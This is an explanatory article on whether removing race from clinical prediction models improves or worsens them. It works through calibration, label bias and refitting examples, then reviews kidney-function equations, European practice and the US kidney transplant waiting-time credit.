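# Does leaving out social and demographic context make clinical prediction models better or worse?

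## What a clinical prediction model does with facts about a patient

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that estimates a patient's present condition or future risk from recorded facts, such as age, blood pressure, a laboratory result or an earlier illness. Doctors use these models to decide who needs a scan, a drug or a specialist, and health systems use them to allocate scarce resources such as donor organs. Some models also use the patient's race or ethnicity, and a few use facts about income or neighbourhood. Since about 2020, several American medical societies have removed race from their models, arguing that including it treats a social category as biological. Other researchers object that removing race can make the estimates less accurate for the patients it was meant to help.

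### Estimating a quantity and forecasting an event

Some models estimate a quantity that exists now but is cumbersome to measure directly. For example, laboratories calculate how fast the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in a blood sample. A doctor who doubts the result can still measure the rate directly.

Other models forecast an event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years. Their forecasts can't be checked this way for a single patient, who will either have the heart attack or not. A forecast of 10% can be checked only across many similar patients, about one in ten of whom should have a heart attack. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting standard for the field, also covers models that give the probability that a disease is already present. It estimates that thousands of new models are produced each year.

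Developers build all of these in much the same way. They collect the records of past patients, choose the inputs, and choose a label, meaning the recorded outcome that the model is to predict. In regression, the method behind most of the older calculators, a computer then searches for the weight (the coefficient) on each input that brings the model's results closest to the labels. For an event, the equation often has this form:

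log(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx + γB

Here p is the patient's risk, x is a test result, and B equals 1 for patients of a given race and 0 for everyone else. The number γ is the race term. A model with an input like B is race-aware, and a model without one is race-unaware, even if its other inputs carry some of the same information.

Race can raise or lower the risk a clinical prediction model gives a patient, by amounts that vary widely between models. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, collected thirteen tools that included race. A heart failure score from the American Heart Association adds three points for any patient who is not Black, which indicates a higher risk of death. The Society of Thoracic Surgeons' calculator put the risk of death in a low-risk bypass operation at 0.492% for a white patient and 0.586% for a Black patient with otherwise identical entries.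 The American version of FRAX, a fracture calculator, multiplied a woman's risk by 0.43 if she was Black. According to *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, race or ethnicity is an input in only 1.9% of the decision tools examined on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, but doctors use some of these tools every day.

The choice of label matters as much as the choice of inputs. A model can predict its label very well and still mislead if the label differs from what clinicians care about. For instance, one widely used program selected patients for extra nursing support by predicting their medical costs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them.

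### Ranking, calibration and the point of decision

Statisticians judge a model on discrimination and calibration, which are easy to confuse. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people who have the outcome above those who do not. The common measure is the c statistic, also known as the area under the curve or AUC. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome was given a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Calibration is agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% should have the outcome, both overall and within any group that matters.

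A model can rank patients well and still estimate their risks badly, because ranking depends only on order. Suppose a model is right for everyone, and we then halve its estimates for one group. The order of patients within that group stays the same, so the group's c statistic doesn't change, even though every estimate is half what it should be. If the group is small, the c statistic for the whole population may hardly change either. In practice, such errors arise because a model fitted to a mixed population is weighted towards its largest group. Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues (2024) point out in *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)* that where risk differs by race, race-unaware models produce an average that mostly reflects the majority.

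A doctor offers a drug, a scan or a place on a waiting list when a patient's predicted value is above a decision threshold. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes this threshold as the point where the expected benefit of acting equals the expected harm. For lung cancer screening, the recommended threshold is a 2% risk. In data from a large American screening trial, 74% of Black participants were above it, compared with 62% of white, 36% of Hispanic and 35% of Asian participants. Screening all four groups at the white rate would mean lowering the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic people and raising it to about 2.6% for Black people. So a gap in treatment rates between groups is not in itself a fault in the model.

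A gap in error rates between groups does not show that a model serves one of them badly, either. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups, one with a heavier burden of the same risk factors. They then tested the equation that had generated the data, so the predicted risks were correct by construction. Calibration was perfect in both groups, and the c statistics were 0.683 and 0.684. At a 10% threshold, the model caught 42% of the events in the low-risk group and 78% in the high-risk group, and it raised false alarms for 19% and 54% of those who had no event. Any measure that depends on a cut-off will differ between groups in this way when their underlying risks differ. Ladin and colleagues therefore prefer to judge whether a model serves a group by its calibration within that group.

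Net benefit turns accuracy into consequences. It counts the patients whom a model correctly sends for treatment, subtracts a weighted count of those it sends needlessly, and divides by the number of all patients:

net benefit = (correctly treated − needlessly treated × t / (1 − t)) / all patients

The weight on needless treatments comes from the threshold t. A doctor who starts treating at a 7.5% risk is in effect willing to treat about twelve people needlessly to reach one who needs it, so each needless treatment counts against a model about a twelfth as much as a correct one counts for it. When a new model replaces an old one, net benefit can change only through reclassification, meaning that patients move across the threshold.

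All this assumes that patients want an accurate prediction. Often they do, since too much treatment and too little both do harm. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, distinguish these cases from those in which patients compete for something scarce, like a transplant, and each is better off with whatever prediction moves them up the queue. In those cases, even an accurate model can lead to an allocation that many people would consider unfair.

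### What race records

Race in a medical record is a social category. At a workshop of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the legal scholar Dorothy Roberts traced it to the era of European conquest and slavery, when it was used to justify both. The best source is the patient's own answer on a form, but the categories differ between forms. Most American forms follow the federal Office of Management and Budget, which long used five races and two ethnicities and recently added a Middle Eastern or North African category. France and the Netherlands have laws against collecting such data.

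Race is only loosely connected with ancestry. Vyas and colleagues cite studies that find more genetic variation within racial groups than between them. An equation with a race term also requires a race to be entered for every patient. Vyas and colleagues ask what a doctor should enter for a patient with a white mother and a Black father, which the guidelines did not specify.

The more plausible reason race so often predicts health is its connection with living conditions. Social determinants of health are the living conditions that affect people's health. The US Department of Health and Human Services sorts them into five domains: economic stability, education, health care, neighbourhood and built environment, and social and community context (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021, *Algorithm Fairness in AI for Medicine and Healthcare*). Medical records hold little information about these conditions,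 but they usually include race, which therefore becomes a proxy, a variable that stands in for another, as a postcode can for income.

What a proxy stands for can depend on where the data came from. In the records behind the heart failure score, Black patients died in hospital less often than others, which surprised the developers. Coots and colleagues suggest one explanation. Patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to be admitted to a cardiology ward, and Black patients are less likely to have a cardiologist, so the Black patients on those wards may have been a small group who had received unusually good care. If so, the three points reflect who was admitted to those wards, and the score might underestimate Black patients' risk in a hospital that mostly treats poor people.

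A model that leaves out race can still include proxies for it. Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, name insurance status and patterns of other illnesses as inputs that can carry the same information. Chen and colleagues make the argument using COMPAS, a reoffending score used in the courts that has no race input. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44% of Black and 22% of white defendants had received medium or high scores. The general point holds, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The flawless model in the simulation by Ladin and colleagues produced an even wider gap in false alarms simply because the two groups differed in risk.

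### The dispute since 2020

The present debate began with an article by Vyas and colleagues, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in the summer of 2020. They objected that developers who found a correlation between race and an outcome put race into the equation and seldom established what it was a proxy for. They argued that most such corrections assume, without saying so, that race reflects genetic differences, while the differences in large data sets more likely reflect the effects of racism. In their view, a correction that steers care away from people who already get less of it then entrenches the disparity. They wanted anyone who builds or uses such a tool to ask whether the statistical evidence is robust, whether a plausible causal mechanism exists, and whether the correction would relieve or worsen inequity. They also wrote that "we do not believe that physicians should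 ignore race", which many summaries of their case omit.

Robeznieks reports in *Why clinical algorithms fall short on race* that the article soon prompted Richard Neal, chair of the House Ways and Means Committee, to take up the issue. In September 2020, Congress asked the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to review the evidence. The resulting review, *Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Health*, was published in December 2023 and covered 58 studies. Seventeen examined how algorithms affect disparities: eleven found that they maintained or worsened them, five that they might reduce them, and one that they had no effect. Only four of the algorithms in those 17 studies used race or ethnicity as an input, and three of the four actually or potentially narrowed disparities. The evidence is thin, however, because only seven of the 58 studies used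 an algorithm to manage real patients or reported real patients' outcomes, while the rest simulated the results.

Between November 2020 and November 2021, Ladin and colleagues held five meetings of a panel of fourteen experts, who agreed on 31 statements and declined to recommend removing race from all prediction models. For decisions that a patient and doctor make together, the panel would allow race only if its effect is statistically robust, large enough to change some decisions, and not already captured by other information a clinic can obtain. For rationing, the panel would choose whether to include race based on the aim of reducing disparities. It took seriously the possible harms of including race, such as entrenching the idea that race is biological and reducing patients' trust, though it knew of no direct evidence that trust is lost.

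The two sides differ most over whether a race term needs a causal explanation. Vyas and colleagues say it does. Ladin and colleagues argue that prediction needs only a correlation that stays stable in similar patients, and that a higher risk is real even if nobody can explain it. This is statistically correct, but the heart failure score shows why the causal question still matters. Without some idea of what race stands for in a data set, it is hard to know in which hospitals the correlation will hold.

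### Three ways of leaving race out

"Removing race" can mean deleting the race term from an old equation, refitting the model without race, or replacing race with a better measurement. The results can differ widely, as an invented example shows.

Suppose 1,000 patients have the same test result. Group A has 800 of them, with a true risk of 5%, and group B has 200, with a true risk of 10%. Forty people in group A and twenty in group B will have the event. A race-aware model fitted to accurate records predicts a risk of 5% for group A and 10% for group B.

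Deleting the race term leaves the rest of the equation unchanged, even though the other coefficients were estimated with that term included. If group A was the reference group, everybody now gets 5%. The model predicts 50 events and 60 occur, so it underestimates risk for group B and for all patients combined. Many hospitals made this change to the old kidney equation when they began to report the non-Black result for every patient.

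Refitting means estimating all the coefficients again without the race input. Every patient now gets a predicted risk of 6%. The model predicts 60 events and 60 occur, so it looks well calibrated to anyone who checks only the total. But 6% is still too high for group A and much too low for group B. This error appears only in calibration by group, which Ladin and colleagues complain that developers who dropped race have not always published. In a model with many inputs, refitting also shifts weight onto whatever correlates with race, which moves the two groups' estimates part of the way back towards their true values. That can't happen here because the patients all have the same test result.

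The effect of this miscalibration on care depends on the treatment threshold. At 7.5%, nobody is treated under the refitted model, so group B misses a treatment its members should have. At 5.5%, everybody is treated, and group A is overtreated. In that group, 40 members benefit and 760 are treated without benefit, which is a net loss at that threshold. Below 5% or above 10%, the refitted and race-aware models lead to the same care for every patient, so the miscalibration harms no one, though it is just as large.

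Replacing race takes more work. Suppose the difference in risk between the groups comes entirely from an exposure, such as a pollutant at work, that raises a patient's risk from 4% to 14%. If one in ten members of group A and six in ten members of group B have had the exposure, the average risks are 5% in group A and 10% in group B, as before. A model that uses the exposure instead of race is calibrated for both groups and also separates higher-risk from lower-risk patients within each group. At a threshold of 7.5%, the race-aware model treated 80 people in group B whose risk was only 4% and did not treat 80 people in group A whose risk was 14%.

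| Model | Estimate for group A | Estimate for group B | Treated at a 7.5% threshold | Net benefit per 1,000 patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race-aware | 5% | 10% | 200 (all of group B) | 5.4 |
| Race term deleted | 5% | 5% | nobody | 0 |
| Refitted without race | 6% | 6% | nobody | 0 |
| Exposure in place of race | 4% or 14% | 4% or 14% | 200 (all the exposed) | 14.1 |

In practice, replacing race is rarely this simple, because someone has to know what race was standing in for and then measure it in every patient. The Kidney Donor Risk Index, for example, rates donated kidneys and rated those from Black donors lower without a stated reason. Vyas and colleagues note that some transplant researchers have proposed testing donors for variants of the APOL1 gene instead of using race. Removing an input is easier, and more studies have done it. AHRQ counted 24 that removed an input,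 usually race, and five that replaced one with something else.

The example so far assumed accurate records. If instead only 30% of group B's events are recorded, because its members see doctors less often and their illnesses go undiagnosed, the data contain six events among its 200 members rather than twenty. The race-aware model then predicts a 3% risk for group B. The race-unaware model, refitted to the same data, spreads 46 recorded events over 1,000 people and predicts 4.6% for everyone. Both predictions are far below group B's true 10%, but the race-aware model's is further off. With a treatment threshold of 4%, using the race-aware model would mean treating group A but not group B, though group B's true risk is twice as high.

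Ordinary checks would not catch this, because predicted and recorded risk in group B are both 3%. Calibration therefore looks perfect, while the race-unaware model appears to overestimate the group's risk. Ladin and colleagues call this kind of mismatch between the recorded outcome and the one that matters "label bias" when its size differs between groups. They warn that the models that look most accurate may be the ones that reproduce it.

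The damage depends on how many events go unrecorded. In the example, both models give 5% when exactly half of group B's events are recorded. When more than half are recorded, group B's recorded rate is higher than group A's, and the race-aware model is nearer the truth. So when a disadvantaged group has a higher recorded risk despite under-diagnosis, the race term moves its estimate in the right direction, but probably not far enough. Ladin and colleagues make a similar argument about diabetes and cancers of the colon, prostate and lung, where under-diagnosis would shrink the gap between Black and white patients and cannot have created it.

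A race term is hardest to judge when it lowers the predicted risk for a group that gets less care, as in the heart failure and fracture scores that Vyas and colleagues listed. If Black women have a low recorded fracture rate because they have fewer fractures, deleting the term sends women for treatment they do not need, but if the rate is low because they get fewer X-rays, keeping it withholds treatment from women who need it. Developers cannot tell which explanation is right from the records they used to fit the model.

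## Kidney function estimates without race

Doctors can measure kidney function directly, so the developers of kidney equations had a check that the developers of heart failure and fracture scores lacked. Doctors inject a substance that the kidneys filter out, such as iohexol, and take blood samples over about four hours to see how fast it disappears. This gives the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the volume of blood plasma that the kidneys clear in a minute. All GFR values below are in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. Under-diagnosis can't distort this measurement as it distorts records of fractures or heart attacks, because the test detects poor kidney function whether or not anyone has diagnosed it. So when researchers removed race from the equations, they could measure the effect on accuracy.

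### From creatinine to an estimate

Taking blood samples over four hours is too much for routine care, so laboratories measure creatinine instead. Muscles release it at a fairly steady rate and the kidneys remove it, so its level in the blood rises when the kidneys filter less. But the level also depends on how much muscle a person has and whether they recently ate meat or fish. A weightlifter with healthy kidneys can have the same creatinine level as a frail old woman whose kidneys are failing. The equations include age and sex partly to account for differences in muscle.

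The race term came in with the MDRD equation of 1999, which takes its name from a trial called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease. The standard version multiplied the result by 1.21 for a Black patient. In 2009 a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) published a replacement with a smaller race term, 1.159:

GFR = 141 × min(C/κ, 1)^a × max(C/κ, 1)^−1.209 × 0.9929^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

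C is creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The exponent a is −0.411 for men and −0.329 for women, and it applies only when creatinine is below κ. Above κ, doubling creatinine cuts the estimate by 57%. Each additional year of age lowers the estimate by 0.7%.

Both groups of developers added the race term because, in their data, Black participants had higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured GFR. The usual explanation was that Black people have more muscle. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), the term came from studies with few Black patients and a false theory about creatinine. The claim about few Black patients doesn't fit the 2009 equation, which was developed with data from 8,254 participants, 2,601 of them Black. A later study that measured muscle found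 evidence against the muscle explanation.

Doctors formally diagnose kidney disease when GFR stays below 60 for three months, and specialists usually want to see patients whose GFR is below 30. In the United States, a patient can start collecting waiting time for a transplant at 20. For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.68, the 2009 equation gives 18.0 if he is not Black, which qualifies him, and 20.9 if he is Black, which does not. In effect, a Black patient had to wait until his kidney function fell to a level the equation would have scored as 17.3 for anyone else. The delay depended on how fast his kidneys were failing, and for some patients it lasted years.

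### Testing the equations against measured GFR

In September 2020, when some American hospitals were already removing the race term, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology convened a task force on the question. According to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023), the task force considered 26 ways of estimating GFR over ten months and heard testimony from patients and doctors. It heard concerns about patients of mixed race and about how a change would affect drug doses.

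The main evidence on accuracy came from Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*. Four of the team sat on the task force. They tested the 2009 equation, the same equation with the race term deleted, and a new one refitted to the 2009 data without race. They also tested equations that use cystatin C, a small protein that the kidneys clear from the blood and that depends much less on muscle. The test data came from 4,050 people with a measured GFR, 579 of them Black, whose records were not used to build the equations. The table gives the median error in each group.

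| Equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Creatinine, race-aware (2009) | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| Creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race (2021) | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |
| Cystatin C alone, race-unaware | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 0.8 |
| Both markers, race-aware | 2.5 too high | 0.6 too high | 1.9 |
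| Both markers, refitted without race | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 3.0 |

Refitting the equation without race did not shrink the gap in error between Black and other participants that deleting the race term had opened. Estimates were now too low for Black participants by about as much as they were too high for everyone else. Inker and colleagues also varied the proportion of Black participants in the development data from 0 to 100%, which moved error from one group to the other without changing the gap. With creatinine alone and no race input, a gap of about this size seems unavoidable.

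The task force recommended the refitted equation anyway, together with wider use of cystatin C. There is a reasonable case for that choice, because refitting made large errors about equally common in Black participants and others. Inker and colleagues calculated the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value, a common standard known as P30. P30 was 85.1% in Black participants and 89.5% in others with the race-aware equation, and 87.2% and 86.5% with the refitted one. The gap narrowed partly because large errors became more common among participants who are not Black. American laboratories have largely adopted the new equation, but some language models have continued to include the old race term in their answers.

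Two details in the paper weaken the common claim that the old equation made Black patients' kidneys look much healthier than they were. The equation had no bias in either group in the data CKD-EPI used to build it. And when Inker and colleagues corrected the test data for differences in how laboratories had measured GFR, the equation no longer overestimated GFR in Black participants and instead underestimated it in the others. The 3.2 gap between the groups remained after this correction, so the old equation did give Black patients higher estimates, relative to their measured GFR, than it gave others. The new equation has a larger gap in the opposite direction.

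The study could also hardly test any of the equations near a GFR of 20, the threshold for joining the transplant list, where errors matter most, because only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the test data had a measured GFR below 30. Inker and colleagues found broadly similar results at different levels of kidney function, but 14 people are too few to show much about who should join the list.

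Pooling more studies has not settled the matter. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (Yan, Williams and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve studies with 44,721 patients; six of the studies compared Black patients with others. Creatinine equations underestimated GFR by an average of 2.1 in Black patients and 1.3 in the rest. These averages mix equations with and without the race term, whose opposite errors partly cancel out. Individual results for Black patients ranged from 9.0 too high to 12.3 too low. Equations using only cystatin C had average errors under 1 in both groups.

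Yan and colleagues conclude that creatinine equations are inaccurate by at least as much as any effect of the race term, which is fair for an individual patient. Even when 90% of estimates fall within 30% of the true value (a P30 of 90%), a patient with a true GFR of 59 can easily get an estimate in the 40s or the 70s. But random errors like these move patients across a threshold in both directions and roughly cancel across a population, while including or omitting a race term shifts a whole group's estimates in the same direction. A systematic error too small to notice in any one patient can therefore move many thousands of people across the threshold.

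### What the race term stood for

If race was a stand-in for muscle, measuring muscle should make the race term unnecessary. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, tested this in 1,248 American adults with chronic kidney disease, 458 of them Black. All had a measured GFR, and the researchers also had data on their weight, height, estimated fat-free mass, reported protein intake and the creatinine in a day's urine.

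In an equation that otherwise used only creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a measured GFR 12.8% higher than predicted. Adding height reduced this difference to 12.0%, fat-free mass to 12.4%, and urinary creatinine to 10.7%. The best combination of measures Hsu and colleagues found still left 8.7%. Diet did not explain the rest, as Black participants reported eating less protein, which should have lowered their creatinine. Differences in muscle mass therefore explain at most a third of the difference, at least with the measurements a large study can make.

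They then replaced race with the percentage of African genetic ancestry, and the equation worked about as well. An equation with neither input underestimated GFR in Black participants by a median of 4.0, compared with 1.1 with race and 1.3 with ancestry. Without either input, 31% of estimates were within 10% of the measured value, compared with 42% with one of them. I don't think this design can show that the difference in creatinine is genetic, because the median African ancestry was 82.6% in participants who identified as Black and 0.2% in the others. With so little overlap, the two variables carry nearly the same information, so anything associated with being Black in America is also associated with the ancestry score.

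Using cystatin C instead of creatinine makes it possible to estimate kidney function accurately without race. At the same age, sex and measured GFR, cystatin C differed by only 0.03% between Black participants and others. An equation with cystatin C, age and sex was off by 0.3 in both groups, and adding race or ancestry made no meaningful difference. Switching markers also meant that researchers could leave out race without first finding out why creatinine differs between groups.

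Cystatin C is less precise when used alone than when combined with creatinine. In Inker and colleagues' test data, its P30 alone was 84.6% for Black participants and 88.9% for other participants, no better than creatinine's. An equation using both markers without race had a P30 above 90% in both groups. It beat the old race-aware creatinine equation on P30 in both groups, but the gap between the groups was about the same size, in the opposite direction.

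### Who gains and who loses a diagnosis

Most of the reclassification happens near a GFR of 60, because far more people have a GFR near 60 than near 20. Inker and colleagues applied the equations to a national health survey and scaled the results up to the adult population. With the old equation, 4.56 million Black adults had chronic kidney disease. Refitting the equation without race raised this to 5.18 million, and deleting the race term without refitting raised it to 5.65 million. Among everyone else, the refitted equation lowered the number from 25.17 million to 22.02 million, so about five people would lose the diagnosis for every one who gained it. When the equations used both creatinine and cystatin C, the changes were much smaller, with the number falling by 0.14 million for Black adults and 1.45 million for others.

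Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a higher projection, that 5.51 million non-Black adults would lose the diagnosis. He argues that the old equation led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same measured GFR, and that the new one doesn't. He is closer to right about equations that use only creatinine than the task force's defenders usually admit, but his argument is much weaker against an equation that includes cystatin C.

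Real patient records show the same pattern. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) recalculated kidney function for 1.5 million adults in the US Military Health System, which covers service members, retirees and their families. It counted patients as having chronic kidney disease only if their low estimates persisted for 90 days. Under the 2021 equation, 2,409 Black adults gained the diagnosis, a rise of 58%, and 8,383 non-Black adults lost it, a fall of 30%. The median age was 60 among those who gained the diagnosis and 71 among those who lost it. A Veterans Affairs study that Oliver and colleagues cite found that 66,190 Black patients gained the diagnosis and 289,242 non-Black patients lost it.

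Some patients who lose a diagnosis never had much wrong with their kidneys and are better off without the label. Others do have kidney disease and will get treatment later than they should. Comparing the two estimates without measured GFR can't show how many patients belong to each group. Inker and colleagues identify both overdiagnosis among Black patients and underdiagnosis among non-Black patients as dangers.

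The change in equation also affects drug dosing. Doctors generally stop metformin, a common diabetes drug, when GFR falls below 30. Under the 2009 equation, a 70-year-old Black man with an estimate of 31 could stay on it, and a 70-year-old white man with an estimate of 29 could not. From the same blood tests, the 2021 equation gives the Black man 29 and the white man 31, which reverses both decisions. Metformin builds up in the body when the kidneys are failing, so an estimate that is too high can lead to an overdose, while one that is too low can deprive a patient of a drug that would have helped.

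A lower estimate can also make a patient eligible for treatment. SGLT2 inhibitors, which slow kidney disease, are for patients with reduced GFR, and some guidelines set the range at 20 to 60. A Black patient whose estimate falls from 63 to 58 may become eligible, and a white patient whose estimate rises from 58 to 63 may lose eligibility. Among patients with kidney disease in the military data, 45.8% of Black patients and 44.0% of others crossed a threshold that could change their care. Oliver and colleagues don't know how these changes have affected patients' health, and I have seen no study that measures this.

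### Why Britain and the rest of Europe chose differently

European health systems mostly kept the 2009 equation and use the non-Black value for everyone, which amounts to deleting the race term. Deletion gave the worst errors for Black patients in the results above, but these systems chose it mostly because of their demographics. Refitting raises the estimate of every patient who isn't Black, so in a country where nearly all patients are white, it would reduce the error for a few patients and make the equation worse for almost everybody else. The 2024 international guideline on kidney disease allows for this by advising each region to use a validated equation that suits its population.

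Some countries could not have used a race term. Sweden, for example, does not allow the collection of data on ethnicity. In Britain, the objection was that the American race term might not fit British patients. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* (Gama, Clery and colleagues, 2021) compared estimates with measured GFR in 1,888 patients at a London hospital, of whom 266 were Black. With the race term, the 2009 equation overestimated GFR in Black patients by an average of 20.3. Without it, the average overestimate fell to 6.7, and the share of estimates within 30% of the measured value rose from 56% to 77%. A race term fitted to the London data was only 1.018.

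This is strong evidence that the term made individual estimates worse in that hospital, but weaker evidence that Black patients there need no adjustment relative to white ones. Nearly three-quarters of the patients came from the haematology department, and the equation overestimated GFR in white patients too, by 14.3. With the term, the overestimate was 6.0 larger for Black patients than for white patients. Without it, the overestimate was 7.6 smaller for Black patients, so the gap between the groups changed direction and grew slightly. Gama and colleagues also found that Black patients' creatinine was 13.8% higher than white patients' at the same age, sex and measured GFR, which is hard to reconcile with a race term of 1.018. Perhaps the equation fitted these patients poorly, and removing the term happened to offset part of a larger error.

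The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the health service in England, dropped its advice to adjust for Black ethnicity in 2021 and asked for research on which equation works best in minority groups. In *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, Lamb, Barratt and colleagues (2026) measured GFR in 1,167 adults with moderate kidney disease at six English centres, but only 60 were Black and 66 South Asian. The 2021 equation was less accurate in Black than in white participants, while deleting the race term from the 2009 equation did not significantly reduce its accuracy in Black people. With only 60 Black participants, a real loss of accuracy could easily have gone unnoticed, and Lamb and colleagues say that their study cannot answer NICE's question.

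Across the whole cohort, the choice between the old and new creatinine equations was closer than the European position suggests. P30 was 90.2% for the 2009 equation and 88.0% for the 2021 one, but the 2009 equation underestimated GFR by an average of 2.5, while the 2021 equation had no average error. Part of that underestimate may come from recruitment. The researchers enrolled people because their estimates were low, so they probably included some whose creatinine made their kidneys look worse than they were. Equations using both markers had a P30 of 94.9%, with or without the 2021 refit.

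Cystatin C would solve much of the problem in Europe too, but NICE does not recommend it, citing a lack of good evidence. A test costs about £3.80 in England, compared with £0.43 for creatinine. Measurements also vary between laboratories. Lamb and colleagues first used a machine that read too high, and only 72.5% of their cystatin C estimates fell within 30% of the measured value. After they recalibrated the results against another manufacturer's test, 89.5% did. An ordinary hospital laboratory can't make that correction itself.

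Some European researchers would prefer an equation from the European Kidney Function Consortium (EKFC). It divides a patient's creatinine by Q, the typical value for healthy people of the same sex in the population concerned. For a patient over 40 with creatinine above Q, the formula is:

GFR = 107.3 × (C/Q)^−1.132 × 0.990^(age − 40)

The EKFC equation has no race term, but someone still has to choose Q, the creatinine level it treats as typical of healthy people. In *Changing from the CKD-EPI to the EKFC creatinine equation*, Russel, Fu and colleagues (2025) used values from white Swedes for all 1.78 million adults in their Stockholm study because the records didn't show race. Q thus adjusts the estimate for a whole country, as the race term did for an individual patient. The estimates can be accurate on average and still be wrong for a minority whose typical creatinine is different, and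 nobody could check for this in Sweden's routine data.

Russel and colleagues checked what later happened to people who changed category, which the American projections had left open. The EKFC equation gave lower estimates than the 2009 equation and raised the share of adults with a GFR below 60 from 4.5% to 6.2%. It would have increased referrals to kidney specialists by 22% and eligibility for SGLT2 inhibitors by 39%. But after adjustment for age, people who moved to a worse category were less likely to receive dialysis or a transplant than those who stayed in the same category, so diagnosing more people does not necessarily identify those whose kidneys will fail. The study tested a different equation in a mostly white population, so its result is only a reason for caution about the American change.

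### Repairing the transplant list

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for allocating donated organs in the United States, made two changes that news reports often treat as one. The first, which took effect on 27 July 2022, barred hospitals from using a formula with a race term to decide when a patient qualifies for the waiting list. Hospitals could choose any formula without one, and the choice affects the estimate. The 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.68 now qualifies either way, with an estimate of 18.0 if his hospital deletes the race term from the 2009 equation and 19.2 if it uses the 2021 equation.

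The same change can disadvantage white patients. In the military data, the 2021 equation raised the number of Black adults with an estimate below 20 from 144 to 191 and lowered the number of other adults from 719 to 515. Two years after the rule took effect, OPTN (2024) reported that Black candidates' chances of getting onto the list and of qualifying for waiting time had improved, and that their share of new registrations had risen slightly.

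The new formula did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late, so OPTN made a second change for them. Its board approved the change unanimously on 5 December 2022, and it took effect on 5 January 2023, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Every transplant programme had to search its list for Black candidates whom the race term had held back. According to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), the programme needed an old laboratory result that gave an estimate above 20 with the race term and 20 or below without it. OPTN then backdated the patient's waiting time to the date of that result.

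The waiting-time credit remedies unequal treatment under a threshold, but it is less certain whether it also corrects a medical error. If the old equation was about right for Black patients, as it was in CKD-EPI's own data, then some candidates received credit for time when their true GFR was still above 20. The fairness argument doesn't depend on whether the equation was accurate, since a white patient with the same blood test result would have been collecting time. For the same reason, the credit doesn't prove that the old estimate was wrong.

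Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published the fullest evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives the main figures. The data covered 181,314 candidates, 56,344 of them Black. By June 2025, 21,119 had received credit for extra waiting time. The median credit was 1.7 years, the middle half received between 0.9 and 3.0 years, and one person received 21. The usual wait for a kidney is three to five years, so the median credit is a large move up the queue. Of those who received credit, 7,484 had a transplant during the study.

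The researchers used an interrupted time series, fitting a trend to transplant rates before January 2023 and then looking for a jump at that date and a change of slope after it. Among Black candidates the rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0), then fell by 0.10 a month. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes this as "leveling off", although the rate was falling. The rate for other candidates also fell by 0.10 a month, so the cause of the decline was probably not specific to the policy, and Black candidates' gain relative to the others seems to have lasted.

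The transplant rate for non-Black candidates changed by −0.6 per 1,000, with an interval from −1.8 to 0.7 (HCPLive omits the minus sign from the 0.6), so they may have lost a little or nothing. Donated kidneys are scarce, and if the supply had been fixed, the extra 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have lowered the rate for the others, who are more than twice as numerous, by roughly 2.4 per 1,000. The interval excludes a loss that large. Transplants were increasing overall during these years, which presumably offset some of the loss.

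The credit seems more likely than the new equation to have raised the transplant rate. The equation changed in July 2022, during Khazanchi and colleagues' baseline period, but the rate did not jump until six months later. The new equation also adds people with little waiting time to the list, and most of them will not get a kidney from a deceased donor for years. It may even lower the number of transplants per 1,000 listings for a while. The credit moves up people who have already waited. Lyden and colleagues, using a different method and data up to March 2024, also found that the rate of deceased-donor transplants rose for Black candidates but not for comparable others.

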